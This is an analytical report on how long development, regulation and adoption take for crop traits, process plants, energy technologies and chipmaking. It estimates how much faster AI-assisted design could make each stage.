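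The closest thing to a fair comparison is between the SpaceX and Boeing crew capsules. NASA hired both companies in September 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's contract was worth more, but SpaceX flew its first crew in May 2020 and Boeing in June 2024. Their methods differed in at least one important test. SpaceX launched a rocket to prove its capsule could escape in mid-flight, while Boeing relied on analysis and a test from the ground. But SpaceX had been flying a cargo version of its capsule since 2010, and that head start could explain much of the four-year gap.

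## New crop traits: what developers' surveys show

Companies that develop new crop traits have to wait for plants to grow, so they may be able to test a design only once or twice a year. They also need permission from several countries before they can safely sell seed in one. No public record dates each stage of their work, so the main evidence is surveys in which the companies reported their own figures.

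### From gene to field

A trait is a property such as resistance to an insect or a herbicide. To add one by genetic modification, researchers look for a gene that produces it, often in another species. They join the gene to stretches of DNA that control where and how strongly it acts, and call the result a construct. They insert the construct into plant cells and grow whole plants from those cells. This step, called transformation, often relies on a soil bacterium that naturally transfers DNA into plants. The construct usually lands in a different place in each cell's DNA, and each insertion is called an event. Developers compare many events and keep one in which the trait works and the plant stays healthy.

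The chosen event is often in a variety that is easy to transform but that farmers don't want. Breeders cross it with a popular variety, then repeatedly cross the offspring with that variety, keeping only plants that carry the new gene. Plants from the first cross get half their DNA from the popular variety. Each later cross halves the share from the other parent, so after five more, an average of 98.4% comes from the popular variety. At two generations a year, the six crosses take three years. An AI might help breeders pick the best seedlings and save a generation or two, but each generation still has to flower and set seed.

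Developers then test the plants in many places and send regulators a dossier on the inserted DNA, the plant's composition and its effects on other species. The seed company Pioneer, for example, wants the US government to deregulate an insect-resistant maize. The evidence includes five years of field tests and trials at 12 sites in 2024, according to Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026). A company can test at more sites in the same year, but it has to wait for the next year to test the plants in that year's weather.

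The last step is import approval. Grain from many farms gets mixed in silos and ships, so a developer usually waits for the main buyer countries to approve a crop before selling seed. *A meta analysis of GM crops regulatory approval costs* (2023) cites a count of 144 modified events proposed by 2011. Among 19 countries that had approved at least one of them, the average country had completed food safety reviews for 27%. Developers may not have applied in every country. Still, a single slow buyer country can delay a launch. If five countries each have an independent 80% chance of deciding within three years, the chance that all five will is about 33%.

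### Two surveys of large developers

In 2011, the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta in partnership with the industry's trade body, CropLife International. On average, a new trait took 13.1 years from the start of a discovery project to launch and cost $136 million, according to ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011).

AgbioInvestor, another consultancy, carried out a similar industry-funded survey in 2022. It covered BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta, which by then included most of the businesses in the first survey because of mergers. The average time had risen to 16.5 years, according to AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022), while the cost had fallen to about $115 million. Both surveys covered traits approved for cultivation in two countries and for import in at least five. Both averages are longer than the ten years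 or so that a typical drug takes.

The stage figures from the second survey appear in Beghin, This and Jones (2024), *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes*. The last column shows roughly what determines how long each stage takes.

| Stage | Months | Cost ($ million) | Mainly limited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | 25.5 | 2.8 | Ideas and laboratory tests |
| Late discovery | 27.7 | 4.8 | Laboratory tests |
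| Improving the construct | 28.6 | 13.4 | Laboratory tests and plant growth |
| Producing and selecting events | 35.3 | 21.8 | Plant growth |
| Breeding and wide-area testing | 78.6 | 29.0 | Growing seasons |
| Regulatory studies | 112.2 | 32.9 | Growing seasons and laboratory tests |
| Registration | 92.4 | 10.3 | Regulators' decisions |
| Sum | 400.3 | 115.0 | |

The stages add up to more than 33 years (400 months), twice the 16.5 years that a project takes, so they must overlap a great deal. The survey's best-known result is that regulation takes 51.1% of the time, but this is the share of the 400 months taken by regulatory studies and registration (204.6 months). Because the stages overlap, that share is a poor guide to how much sooner a trait would reach farmers without regulation.

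Beghin and colleagues use AgbioInvestor's chart to estimate when the overlapping stages start: regulatory studies about two and a half years into a project, breeding in year 6 and registration in the middle of year 8. If breeding starts after six years and takes the listed 78.6 months, it ends after about 12.5 years, by which time the regulatory studies would also be complete. Instant registration would then save about four of the 16.5 years, or a quarter. This estimate is rough because Beghin and colleagues also show breeding continuing until launch, which would take longer than 78.6 months. Breeders may be spreading out the work while they wait for regulators.

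Going by the same dates, if AI eliminated everything before breeding, the project would take 10.5 years instead of 16.5, making it 1.57 times as fast. Faster design would save less than that, because researchers spend much of those six years growing transformed plants to see how they turn out.

### How far to trust the companies

The companies have an interest in the result. *Putting a price on plant biotechnology* (2012), in Ontario Grain Farmer, quotes a CropLife Canada vice president who welcomed the first survey for putting "some actual numbers" behind the industry's claims about cost and delay. CropLife Australia (2011) used the survey to ask governments to revisit their requirements.

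The figures may still be right, and other evidence is consistent with them. Beghin and colleagues cite a study by Smart and colleagues, which found that later American applications spent 1,146 days longer in approval than those made before 1997. BASF waited 13 years for European approval of a modified potato.

The split between regulation and other work is harder to trust. In a comparison of cost studies, Genetic Literacy Project (2017) notes that companies attribute an undetermined part of their development costs to regulation. A careful company would run some of the same field trials and safety tests even if no regulator asked for them. Published claims can also mislead. AgroPages reports that regulatory time rose by "almost 140%" between the surveys, but regulation's share rose from 36.7% to 51.1%, an increase of about 39%. The second share is almost 140% of the first, so somebody probably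 mistook the ratio for the increase.

The surveys also cover only traits that succeeded in big crops and many markets, so they leave out abandoned traits, university projects and crops grown for local use. They are good evidence that a global launch takes well over a decade, but they can't show how long it would take under different rules.

### Gene-edited crops

Gene editing provides a partial test, because some countries regulate it less strictly. Researchers use it to change DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving any DNA from another species. Conventional breeding could in principle have produced many of the same changes.

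US rules have changed twice since 2020. That year, the Department of Agriculture exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced. The department reported that certain reviews then took an average of about 41 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). A federal court struck down the rule in December 2024, finding that the department had dismissed, without sound analysis, concerns that modified plants could become weeds, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. At least 99 plants kept their exemptions.

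The department went back to its older rules, which depend largely on whether the developer used a plant pest, such as the bacterium that transfers DNA. Gene-edited plants can still go unregulated if their developers avoid such material, and developers can ask the department whether a particular plant is exempt. A regulated plant needs a petition, which the department is supposed to answer within 180 days but often doesn't. Mozza Foods' petition for soybeans modified to make milk proteins has a 2025 number, but the public comment period opened only in November 2026, Duane Morris reports. The department asked for ideas for new rules in May 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), but the older rules still applied in late November.

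The European Union is moving towards exempting some gene-edited plants from its rules for modified crops. Its new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it won't apply until July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). Plants with small changes that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding will be exempt once authorities have verified them. Plants with larger changes, and any that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides, will still need a full risk assessment.

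Japan already exempts edited plants that contain no foreign DNA, but asks developers to notify the government. In 2017, Japanese researchers published their work on a tomato edited to contain more GABA, a compound sold as good for blood pressure. The company Sanatech Seed notified the government in December 2020 and began selling the tomato in September 2021. Four years from publication to sale is fast, but a tomato for the home market would probably have taken less time than a global maize trait under any rules.

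A fairer comparison would keep the crop the same. Lassoued and colleagues asked experts to make that comparison, and Beghin and colleagues use their answers. On average, the experts expected a gene-edited crop to take five years if it was exempt from regulation as a genetically modified crop, and 11 if it was not. They expected research and development to take three years in both cases. They expected approval to take one year for an exempt crop and five for a regulated one, and launch to take one year and three years respectively. These are expectations rather than measured savings, and the experts disagreed widely about how long approval would take.

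If these estimates are roughly right, lighter rules would make faster design more valuable. Research and development would take up 60% of the time for an exempt crop and 27% for a regulated one. Eliminating it would make the exempt project 2.5 times as fast and the regulated project 1.38 times as fast.

Grapevines would gain much less from either change. Beghin and colleagues estimate that a new edited variety would take 23 years in France under the rules for modified crops and 19 without them. The plants would spend 15 of those years in greenhouses and field trials. Designing the edit in the laboratory would take about six months, so an AI that did it instantly would barely shorten the total.

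Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, doubts that editing is faster at all. It argues that edited traits can have side effects that take a lot of extra time to deal with. That is plausible for ambitious changes to a plant's metabolism, but less so for a small change that breeders already know is harmless.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the best-known case of a modified crop that worked in the laboratory but took decades to reach farmers. In 1999, the plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer produced rice grains containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A shortage of this vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The Philippines approved the rice for cultivation in July 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024.

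Potrykus blames regulation for more than ten years of delay. Rules on modified crops restricted outdoor trials and required a separate safety file for each event, which a public project could barely afford. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice from the beginning, and protesters destroyed a Philippine trial plot in 2013. Halford (2012), in *Toward two decades of plant biotech*, similarly says that regulation had effectively halted the development of modified crops in Europe.

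The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover concluded that the rice wasn't ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and Syngenta's researchers did not report a much better one until 2005. The International Rice Research Institute then spent years breeding one event of the new version into Asian varieties. In field trials, the resulting rice yielded less than the ordinary rice, so the institute had to switch to another event. Indian researchers later found that the inserted DNA in the abandoned event had landed in a gene the plant needs for normal growth.

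The dates mostly support the second account. The formal reviews in the Philippines ran from 2017 to 2021, about four of the 22 years between the first golden grains and the permit. But regulation also made the breeding failure harder to recover from. Developers who must prepare a separate file for every event have good reason to commit to one early, and if that event proves a bad choice, they have to repeat much of the work.

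Both technical setbacks were design problems. An AI that had predicted the right genes and where to insert them without causing harm might have saved perhaps ten years. It would not have helped with the court case, in which the rice's opponents persuaded judges that its safety was still uncertain.

### Herbicide-tolerant soybeans

Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybean spread much faster. The US government deregulated it in 1994, and farmers first planted it in 1996. According to the Department of Agriculture, herbicide-tolerant varieties covered 17% of the US soybean area in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 91% in 2007.

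Farmers growing glyphosate-tolerant soybeans could spray the whole field with glyphosate, a weedkiller many already used, without killing the crop. They already bought soybean seed and owned sprayers, so trying the new soybeans required little more than ordering different seed for the next season. Golden Rice mainly benefits the people who eat it, so farmers have less reason to switch unless buyers pay more or the yield is at least as good.

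If a trait spreads as fast as herbicide-tolerant soy did, diffusion adds only about four years before farmers use it on half their land. Adding those years to the 16.5 in the later survey would reduce the share spent before breeding from 36% to 29%. But herbicide-tolerant soy is close to the best case. The first gene-edited soybeans, which faced much lighter regulation, had low yields and profits and never gained a substantial market share, according to Testbiotech.

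## Readiness levels, first plants and learning curves

Drug makers, aircraft makers and seed companies divide their work into different stages, which makes their records hard to compare. Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a common scale with nine steps, from a basic principle to equipment in regular use. NASA developed the scale to plan space technology, and *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) explained what each level requires. The table shows how *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012) matched the levels to milestones in the development of GPS, the satellite navigation system.

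| Level | What a team has done | GPS milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed a basic principle | Radio signals from Sputnik reveal its orbit |
| 2 | Thought of an application | TRANSIT, the first satellite navigation system |
| 3 | Shown that the critical function works | TIMATION, the first to work in three dimensions |
| 4 | Tested components in a laboratory | Early Air Force and Navy satellites |
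| 5 | Tested components in realistic conditions | Receivers work with simulated satellites |
| 6 | Tested a prototype in realistic conditions | A first-generation GPS satellite works with receivers |
| 7 | Tested a prototype in space | Three second-generation satellites work together |
| 8 | Finished the system and passed its tests | Enough satellites are in orbit for initial use |
| 9 | Used the system in real missions | All 24 satellites are in operation |

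A technology's readiness level depends on its intended use. TRANSIT was a working system that the US Navy used to navigate at sea, but as a step towards GPS it counts only as level 2. Mankins expects that levels 4 and 5 will each cost several times as much as the level before, and that level 8 will usually cost the most.

### How long each step takes

In 1999, Peisen and colleagues published case studies of 19 aeronautical technologies, based on interviews with NASA staff about how long each step had taken. Crépin and colleagues reprint the answers, which give these figures:

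| Step | Technologies | Median years | Mean years | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 to 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 to 5 |
| 3 to 4 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 to 7.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 to 4 |
| 5 to 6 | 19 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 to 22 |
| 6 to 7 | 12 | 1.25 | 2.1 | 0 to 8 |
| 7 to 8 | 12 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 0 to 12 |
| 8 to 9 | 12 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0 to 11 |

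The typical step takes about a year at every level, but a few technologies take far longer, mostly after level 5. The tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane, took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6 and 47 years to complete the whole scale. The medians add up to 8.6 years from level 1 to level 9 and the means to 15, and a planner who used the medians would badly underestimate the slow cases.

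The sample is small and leaves out failures, since every technology in it reached at least level 6. The figures also depend on people's memories. One technology, a graphite-fibre bushing for engine vanes, is recorded as taking exactly 1.9 years at each of the eight steps, so somebody probably remembered a total of about 15 years and divided it evenly. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) confirms that the researchers smoothed the figures when people couldn't remember exact times.

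Their article builds on El-Khoury's 2012 MIT thesis, *Analytic framework for TRL-based cost and schedule models*, which sorts forecasting models by how much they assume. One common assumption is that a technology that has advanced quickly so far will continue to. In the NASA data this holds up to about level 5, but the time taken by those early steps barely helps predict how long the steps after level 6 will take. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest this may be because the technology then passes from a research laboratory to a team building an operational system. Their best forecasting method had only 15% less error than predicting the median time for every technology.

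They also had a much larger set of 582 US Army technologies, but it contains managers' planned dates, which they read off low-resolution charts. Defence programmes often miss such dates.

Crépin and colleagues compared the NASA figures with projects for making surplus nuclear materials safe, and concluded that the two kinds of technology take very similar times to mature. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because they had so few projects that they could have missed even a large difference. The nuclear projects also used a different maturity scale, so the researchers tried 33 ways of converting it to readiness levels, and could test only the steps between levels 5 and 7.

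### Why the scale is a poor clock

The levels record what a team has achieved, not how much work remains. A technology at level 6 may still need long and costly development, while one at level 2 may be easy to develop. Mankins (1998), in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, proposed a second scale for the difficulty of the remaining work. El-Khoury and Kenley add that the numbers only rank the levels, so letters would work as well. Being at level 6 does not mean that a project is two-thirds of the way to level 9 in time, money or any other measure.

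Even a well-documented system can be hard to fit to the readiness scale. Crépin and colleagues count 6.4 years for GPS to go from level 6 to level 9, using figures from an earlier study of defence programme reports. But the first GPS satellite flew in 1978 and the full system was not ready until 1995, 17 years later, so their count must leave out long stretches of calendar time.

Readiness levels can also fall. Mankins says that a new engine for an existing launch vehicle has to start again at a lower level, even though the vehicle is at level 9. Something similar happens when a team moves a component into a new machine, because earlier tests may not cover the new conditions.

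The scale also omits several things a product needs before people will buy it. Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready* describes three technologies that reached level 6 but never made it onto a new aircraft. They included riblets, which are fine grooves that reduce drag, and a coating that insects don't stick to. The researchers who studied the three cases concluded that the readiness assessments had missed problems of everyday service, such as how well riblets resist wear.

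Some technologies have to wait for others. Ford was working on voice controls for cars in 1983, at somewhere between readiness levels 3 and 5. According to a GAO account reproduced by Crépin and colleagues, the company linked the technology to a particular car only in 1993. By then processors were fast enough, memory was cheap enough, and customers wanted more features with less distraction. The controls were ready for product development in 1995 and appeared in 1999 Jaguars. A better algorithm might have run on slower chips and saved some of those first ten years, but it could not have made customers want voice controls sooner.

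### The valley of death

Many technologies lose funding between a working pilot and the first commercial plant, a stretch that investors call the valley of death. Suppose a pilot plant costs $20 million and the first full-size plant costs $400 million. A research grant may cover the pilot but is too small for the full-size plant. A bank can lend $400 million, but it earns only interest if the plant works and may lose much of the loan if it doesn't. If the plant has a one-in-five chance of failing and the bank would recover half the loan after a failure, its expected loss is 10% of the loan, so it would rather finance the third plant than the first.

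Venture capital funds accept more risk, but they look for companies that can grow quickly without huge factories. *Clean energy technology pathways from research to commercialization*, which draws on interviews with more than 50 experts, says that most clean energy companies need too much time and capital to suit these funds.

Thin-film solar panels made from cadmium telluride reached the market after nearly 30 years of research. By 1993, researchers had made a cell that turned a record 15.8% of the light falling on it into electricity, but First Solar, the company that commercialised the panels, did not win its first German contract until 2004. In between, it helped to develop a faster way of coating large panels and used government-funded test sites to prove that they lasted outdoors. European officials also needed reassurance about the cadmium, which is toxic. A silicon shortage then helped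 by raising the price of rival panels. All four of the paper's case studies are successes, so they can't show how many equally good technologies failed for lack of money.

A science-only AI could help by giving lenders a more reliable forecast of how the plant will perform. But lenders would have to learn to trust the forecast, and building some plants is the quickest way to earn that trust.

### From pilot to full size

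Lenders have good reason to treat a pilot as weak evidence that a commercial plant will work. For example, a pilot might use a cylindrical tank in which liquids react and give off heat. If the commercial tank is ten times as wide and ten times as tall, it holds 1,000 times as much liquid and produces 1,000 times as much heat, but its wall has only 100 times the area. Each square metre of wall then has to carry away ten times as much heat to keep the tank from overheating.

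Stirring also gets harder. If engineers keep the same tank shape and stirring power per litre, mixing takes about 4.6 times as long in the big tank, so parts of the liquid may react before they have mixed properly and form unwanted products. To mix as quickly as in the pilot, they would need 100 times as much power per litre.

Engineers can calculate these effects and fit cooling coils or use several smaller tanks. The slow build-up of impurities is harder to predict. A commercial plant usually recycles material that hasn't reacted. If it drains off 1% of the recycled stream on each pass, an impurity that nothing else removes will build up to about 100 times the amount that enters on each pass. A trace that nobody noticed in a laboratory run of a few hours could ruin a catalyst after months of operation. An AI could easily calculate the build-up if somebody had detected the impurity.

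A pilot plant that recycles its materials for long enough will reveal such problems, but it takes money and time. Companies differ on whether it is worthwhile, according to *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study for the US Department of Energy. Some avoid large jumps in scale, while others go straight from the laboratory bench to a commercial plant and build a pilot only as a last resort.

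### What happened to 44 plants

Merrow and colleagues collected confidential data from 34 companies on 44 plants in North America, mostly first-of-a-kind plants for chemicals, fuels and minerals. Their averages for each stage are unusually useful for estimating design's share of the time.

| Stage | Average months | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 | 0 to 170 |
| Project definition (site, layout, main equipment) | 14 | 0 to 54 |
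| Detailed engineering | 20 | 4 to 57 |
| Construction | 24 | 4 to 53 |
| Start-up | 7 | 1 to 34 |
| Sum | 90 | |

The first three stages take up 59 of the 90 months, or 66%. Construction usually begins before engineers have finished half the design, so the whole project takes less than 90 months. If ten months of engineering overlap with construction, a project takes 80 months. Removing the first three stages would leave 31, so the project could be at most 2.6 times as fast. For a pioneer plant whose owner waits for a nearly complete design before building, the limit is 2.9 times. These limits are higher than those for most drugs or grid connections, but they are too high, because research and project definition include laboratory work, site studies and sometimes small test units. The average also includes a few standard plants that needed no research.

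Cost estimates for new technology were almost always too low. In an earlier phase of the study, the researchers looked at ten energy projects, and the estimates for all ten rose sharply even after adjusting for inflation. Companies blamed unexpected inflation, new regulations, bad weather and strikes. Merrow and colleagues had expected the new environmental rules of the 1970s to explain much of the error, but say they were "almost completely wrong". The rules did raise costs, but estimators had mostly allowed for the increase.

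The error depended mainly on how far the technology departed from earlier plants, how complex the plant was, and how thoroughly the company had defined the project before making the estimate. More than half the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. The best predictors of a shortfall were the amount of new technology and whether the plant handled solids, which are more likely than liquids and gases to clog pipes and wear out equipment.

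The number of unproven steps matters because a process plant usually needs all of them to work. If each new step independently has an 85% chance of running as planned, a plant with one such step will probably be fine, but a plant with four has only a 52% chance that all of them work. A company could therefore find each step fairly safe in separate tests and still build a plant with a nearly even chance of falling short.

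Most plants completed start-up within four months, but a few very slow ones raised the average to seven. LanzaJet's Freedom Pines plant in Georgia, the first commercial plant to make jet fuel from ethanol, was also slow. It opened in January 2024, and LanzaJet announced its first jet fuel 22 months later, in November 2025. The opening ceremony may not have coincided with the end of construction, but the gap is still far longer than the one to six months that companies in the RAND study usually planned for.

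The RAND figures cover only completed plants, and the data came from companies that volunteered it. They also predate modern process simulation, which should help designers find more faults before construction. Designers may still face the same odds if companies use the better tools to attempt more ambitious plants.

### Learning curves

The first plant is usually the most expensive of its kind. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles, and that percentage is the learning rate. If C₁ is the cost of the first unit, the cost of unit number x is

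C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b), where the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b)

At a 20% learning rate, b is 0.322. If the first plant costs $100 million, the second costs $80 million, the fourth $64 million, the eighth $51 million and the hundredth $23 million. Each additional plant lowers the cost by less because each doubling takes more plants than the last.

This makes the cost overruns in the RAND study more serious. If the first plant costs twice its estimate, the cost per plant will not fall to that estimate until the ninth plant. Suppose a plant takes four years to plan and build, and each new generation contains as many plants as all the earlier ones together. The ninth plant then belongs to the fifth generation and opens after 20 years.

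Small products can become cheap sooner partly because factories can make them quickly. A factory that makes one unit a day finishes its ninth in nine days. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, explain why the costs of small products also tend to fall more with each doubling of cumulative production. They sort energy technologies by design complexity and by how much each unit has to be adapted to its site or user. Solar panels are simple and standardised, so an improvement on one production line carries over to millions of identical panels. Large nuclear plants are complex and differ from site to site, so a lesson from one may not apply to the next, and the people who learned it may have moved on by the time the next project starts.

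The curve is less reliable as an explanation of the savings. Output, research spending and factory size often grow together, so their effects are hard to separate, and lower prices also increase sales. If much of the saving comes from better designs, an AI might provide it early. For a product whose cumulative output doubles every two years, an AI that found the first three doublings' worth of savings by calculation would bring the cost down to $51 million about six years sooner. If the saving comes from workers making fewer mistakes and suppliers building better machines, most of those six years would still be needed.

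### Whether calculation can replace experience

Some failures in first plants were foreseeable because somebody already knew the relevant fact. Merrow and colleagues quote the kind of remark engineers made afterwards, such as "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." In another, an engineer recalled that a colleague had identified the troublesome substance in the raw material in 1963. An AI that had read the old reports could have warned the designers, and AI would probably help most with failures like these.

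But the warning looks easier in hindsight than it was. The same AI might list 200 possible problems, of which four are real. If each takes two weeks of laboratory work to check, one team would need almost eight years. The AI would have to rank the problems well, which requires the same predictive validity that drug developers find hard to achieve.

Other failures are predictable only as a group. Planners can use the RAND equations to predict that a plant with several new steps and solid materials will probably perform badly, and *Pioneer Plants Study User’s Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains how. This helps a company decide how much money to set aside, but an engineer can't use it to predict which pipe will block.

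Wear, corrosion and ageing catalysts are harder still, because the missing information is often a measurement that takes years. Engineers can speed up some of these tests with heat or stronger chemicals, but they then need evidence that the faster test causes the same damage as normal use. The riblets fall in between, because anyone could have asked in advance whether they would wear out, but finding out how fast required flying them.

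Better foresight would probably save less time during start-up than before it. Eliminating start-up would shorten the average 80-month project by only seven months, although it would also spare some owners years of poor output. An AI that made a pilot plant unnecessary could save more, but the company would have to trust the AI's calculations enough to risk a full-size plant on them.

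## Histories from invention to mass production: energy technologies and chipmaking

Records of pioneer plants end soon after start-up, before the technology has affected many people. Historians follow inventions for longer, often from the first laboratory test to wide use, so their work covers diffusion, which company records mostly leave out. But the total times they report depend heavily on which events they count as the start and end.

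### Thirteen technologies, from laboratory to wide use

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), Gross, Hanna and colleagues traced 13 successful technologies. They dated invention to the first laboratory test or working prototype, and market introduction to the first commercial sale or, for power stations, the first commercial unit to supply the grid. They counted a technology as widely commercialised when the number in use, or the installed capacity, first reached 20% of its peak.

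| Technology | Invention to market (years) | Market to wide use (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television (worldwide) | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Video recorder (UK) | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery (worldwide) | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Solar power (Germany) | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Car (US) | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| Median of all 13 | 18 | 18 | 32 |
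| Mean of all 13 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 36.5 |

Unlike the medians, the mean durations of the stages add up to the mean total. On average, 47% of the time came before market introduction, so removing that stage would make the whole process 1.9 times as fast.

Design accounts for only part of that stage. Solar power spent 37 years in it, yet Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954 and had a panel powering telephone lines in Georgia a year later. For most of that time, solar panels worked but cost too much for the grid. Better designs helped lower the cost, but so did larger factories and growing sales, as learning curves would suggest. Companies also kept improving their products after launch, so some design work falls in the second stage.

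The 20% rule produces some odd results. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the highest number on record, and first reached a fifth of that in 1954, so by this rule the car was not yet in wide use in the 1920s. Gross and colleagues were surprised by this, and explain that growing population and incomes kept raising the peak.

Power technologies took a median of 43 years in total, compared with 27 for consumer products and other devices that use energy. Power stations last for decades, so owners replace them slowly, and engineers need time to develop larger units. The sample includes only four power technologies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

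### The formative phase

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, timed a shorter period, the formative phase, in which companies try out designs and find their first customers. It starts with the first commercial sale that leads to continuing production and ends when 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology. Across 16 energy technologies it lasted 22 years on average, from four years for a refinery process to 85 for stationary steam engines. Without steam engines, the average is 18.

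An AI that produced the first design instantly would not shorten the formative phase, because that phase begins when a product is already on sale. It could help by finding a good design sooner. Carl Benz began selling cars in 1888, but Ford's Model T, which Bento and Wilson regard as the design that set the standard, came about 20 years later. The formative phase ended soon after, in 1911. Gross and colleagues treat the Model T as the car's market introduction, so they start timing the car's spread around when Bento and Wilson's formative phase ends.

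Bento and Wilson tested ten possible explanations for the length of the phase. Technologies that could readily replace an existing one took an average of 17 years, while those that needed new infrastructure or habits took 31. But the second group has only six technologies, and excluding steam engines lowers its average to about 20 years, which removes most of the gap.

The other results are also weak. Bento and Wilson used an 80% confidence level because they had so few cases, and at that level about two of the ten tests would pass by chance. Five passed, but two of those showed the opposite of the expected effect. Unit size, initial cost and product lifetime made no clear difference.

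The clearest pattern is that the Second World War technologies had short formative phases, with 13 years for nuclear power, seven for jet aircraft and four for the refinery process. Bento and Wilson point to military buyers who cared little about price and to companies that shared their patents and know-how. Urgent demand can therefore shorten this phase by years, although three wartime cases can't show how much of the speed came from money and how much from a willingness to accept risk.

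### The dispute over quick transitions

The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool thinks such histories make change look slower than it has to be. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) lists ten transitions that took between one and 16 years. In nine of them, a technology or fuel rose from 1% to 25% of its market, and in the tenth, Ontario, Canada, stopped using coal for electricity. Indonesia's government gave households a free gas stove and cylinder and cut the subsidy for kerosene. The number of gas stoves there rose from 3 million to 43 million between 2007 and 2009.

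Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, reply that Sovacool compares unlike things. They object to his 25% threshold because earlier historians usually waited for 50%, and they say that this alone halves his times. That overstates the effect. On the S-shaped logistic curve that Grubler and colleagues use themselves, the time from market share a to market share b is proportional to

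ln(b / (1 − b)) − ln(a / (1 − a))

This gives 3.50 for a rise from 1% to 25% and 4.60 for one from 1% to 50%, so the higher threshold adds only 31%. Sovacool's slowest case, American air conditioning, would take 21 years to reach 50%, compared with 16 to reach 25%.

Their other objections are stronger. New car sales can change quickly, but the mix of cars on the road changes more slowly because cars last for years. In Brazil, cars that run on any mixture of petrol and ethanol made up 90% of new sales in 2009, five years after their first full year on the market. In 2010 they made up only 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport.

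Grubler and colleagues also object that Sovacool often leaves out the early years or chooses countries that adopted a technology after others had developed it. Sovacool admits that the starting date matters. The adoption of air conditioning in the United States took 16 years if counted from the first cheap window unit in 1947, but 61 years if counted from Willis Carrier's first modern system in 1902.

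The table shows how much the total for one technology depends on the choice of dates. Some of the studies also cover different countries.

| Years | Gross and colleagues | Bento and Wilson, preferred dates | Bento and Wilson, widest dates | Sovacool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 69 | 23 | 82 | – |
| Wind power | 40 | 15 | 115 | – |
| Nuclear power | 39 | 13 | 22 | 11 |
| Mobile phone | 29 | 14 | 55 | – |

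Grubler and colleagues are right that Sovacool's figures don't represent the whole path from invention to use. Fouquet (2016) found in *Historical energy transitions* that even the fastest change of energy source within one sector took 30 years. But Sovacool's cases are good evidence about diffusion, because most of them start with a product that already works. Diffusion can take less than a decade when a government pays for the product and people like it.

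Quick diffusion makes faster design more valuable. If the average technology in Gross and colleagues' study had spread in eight years, as the video recorder did, the time before market introduction would have been 68% of the total instead of 47%. Removing that time would then have made the whole process 3.1 times as fast.

The speed of diffusion also depends on how much else has to change. Grubler and colleagues measure how long a technology or network takes to grow from 10% to 90% of its final extent. By this measure, American railways replaced steam locomotives in 12 years, but building the rail network had taken 54 years. The Soviet Union took about as long to replace its steam locomotives and somewhat less time to build its network, despite a very different political system. An AI-designed battery that fits existing cars could spread much faster than a fuel that needs its own pipelines.

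### How extreme-ultraviolet lithography reached the factory

Averages don't explain why a technology took decades, but individual histories can help. The history of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips is unusually well documented. These machines use lithography, which projects a circuit pattern from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material called resist. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. In 1984, the industry used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but air and glass absorb it, so EUV machines have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

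Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began considering the use of extreme ultraviolet light to print chips in 1984. He lacked mirrors that could focus this light until he came across a paper by Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. He printed patterns with a resolution of 4,000 nanometres in 1986, and the American company AT&T achieved 50 nanometres in 1990, according to *EUV Lithography*. AT&T reached this resolution, 80 times finer than Kinoshita's, about six years after he began considering the idea.

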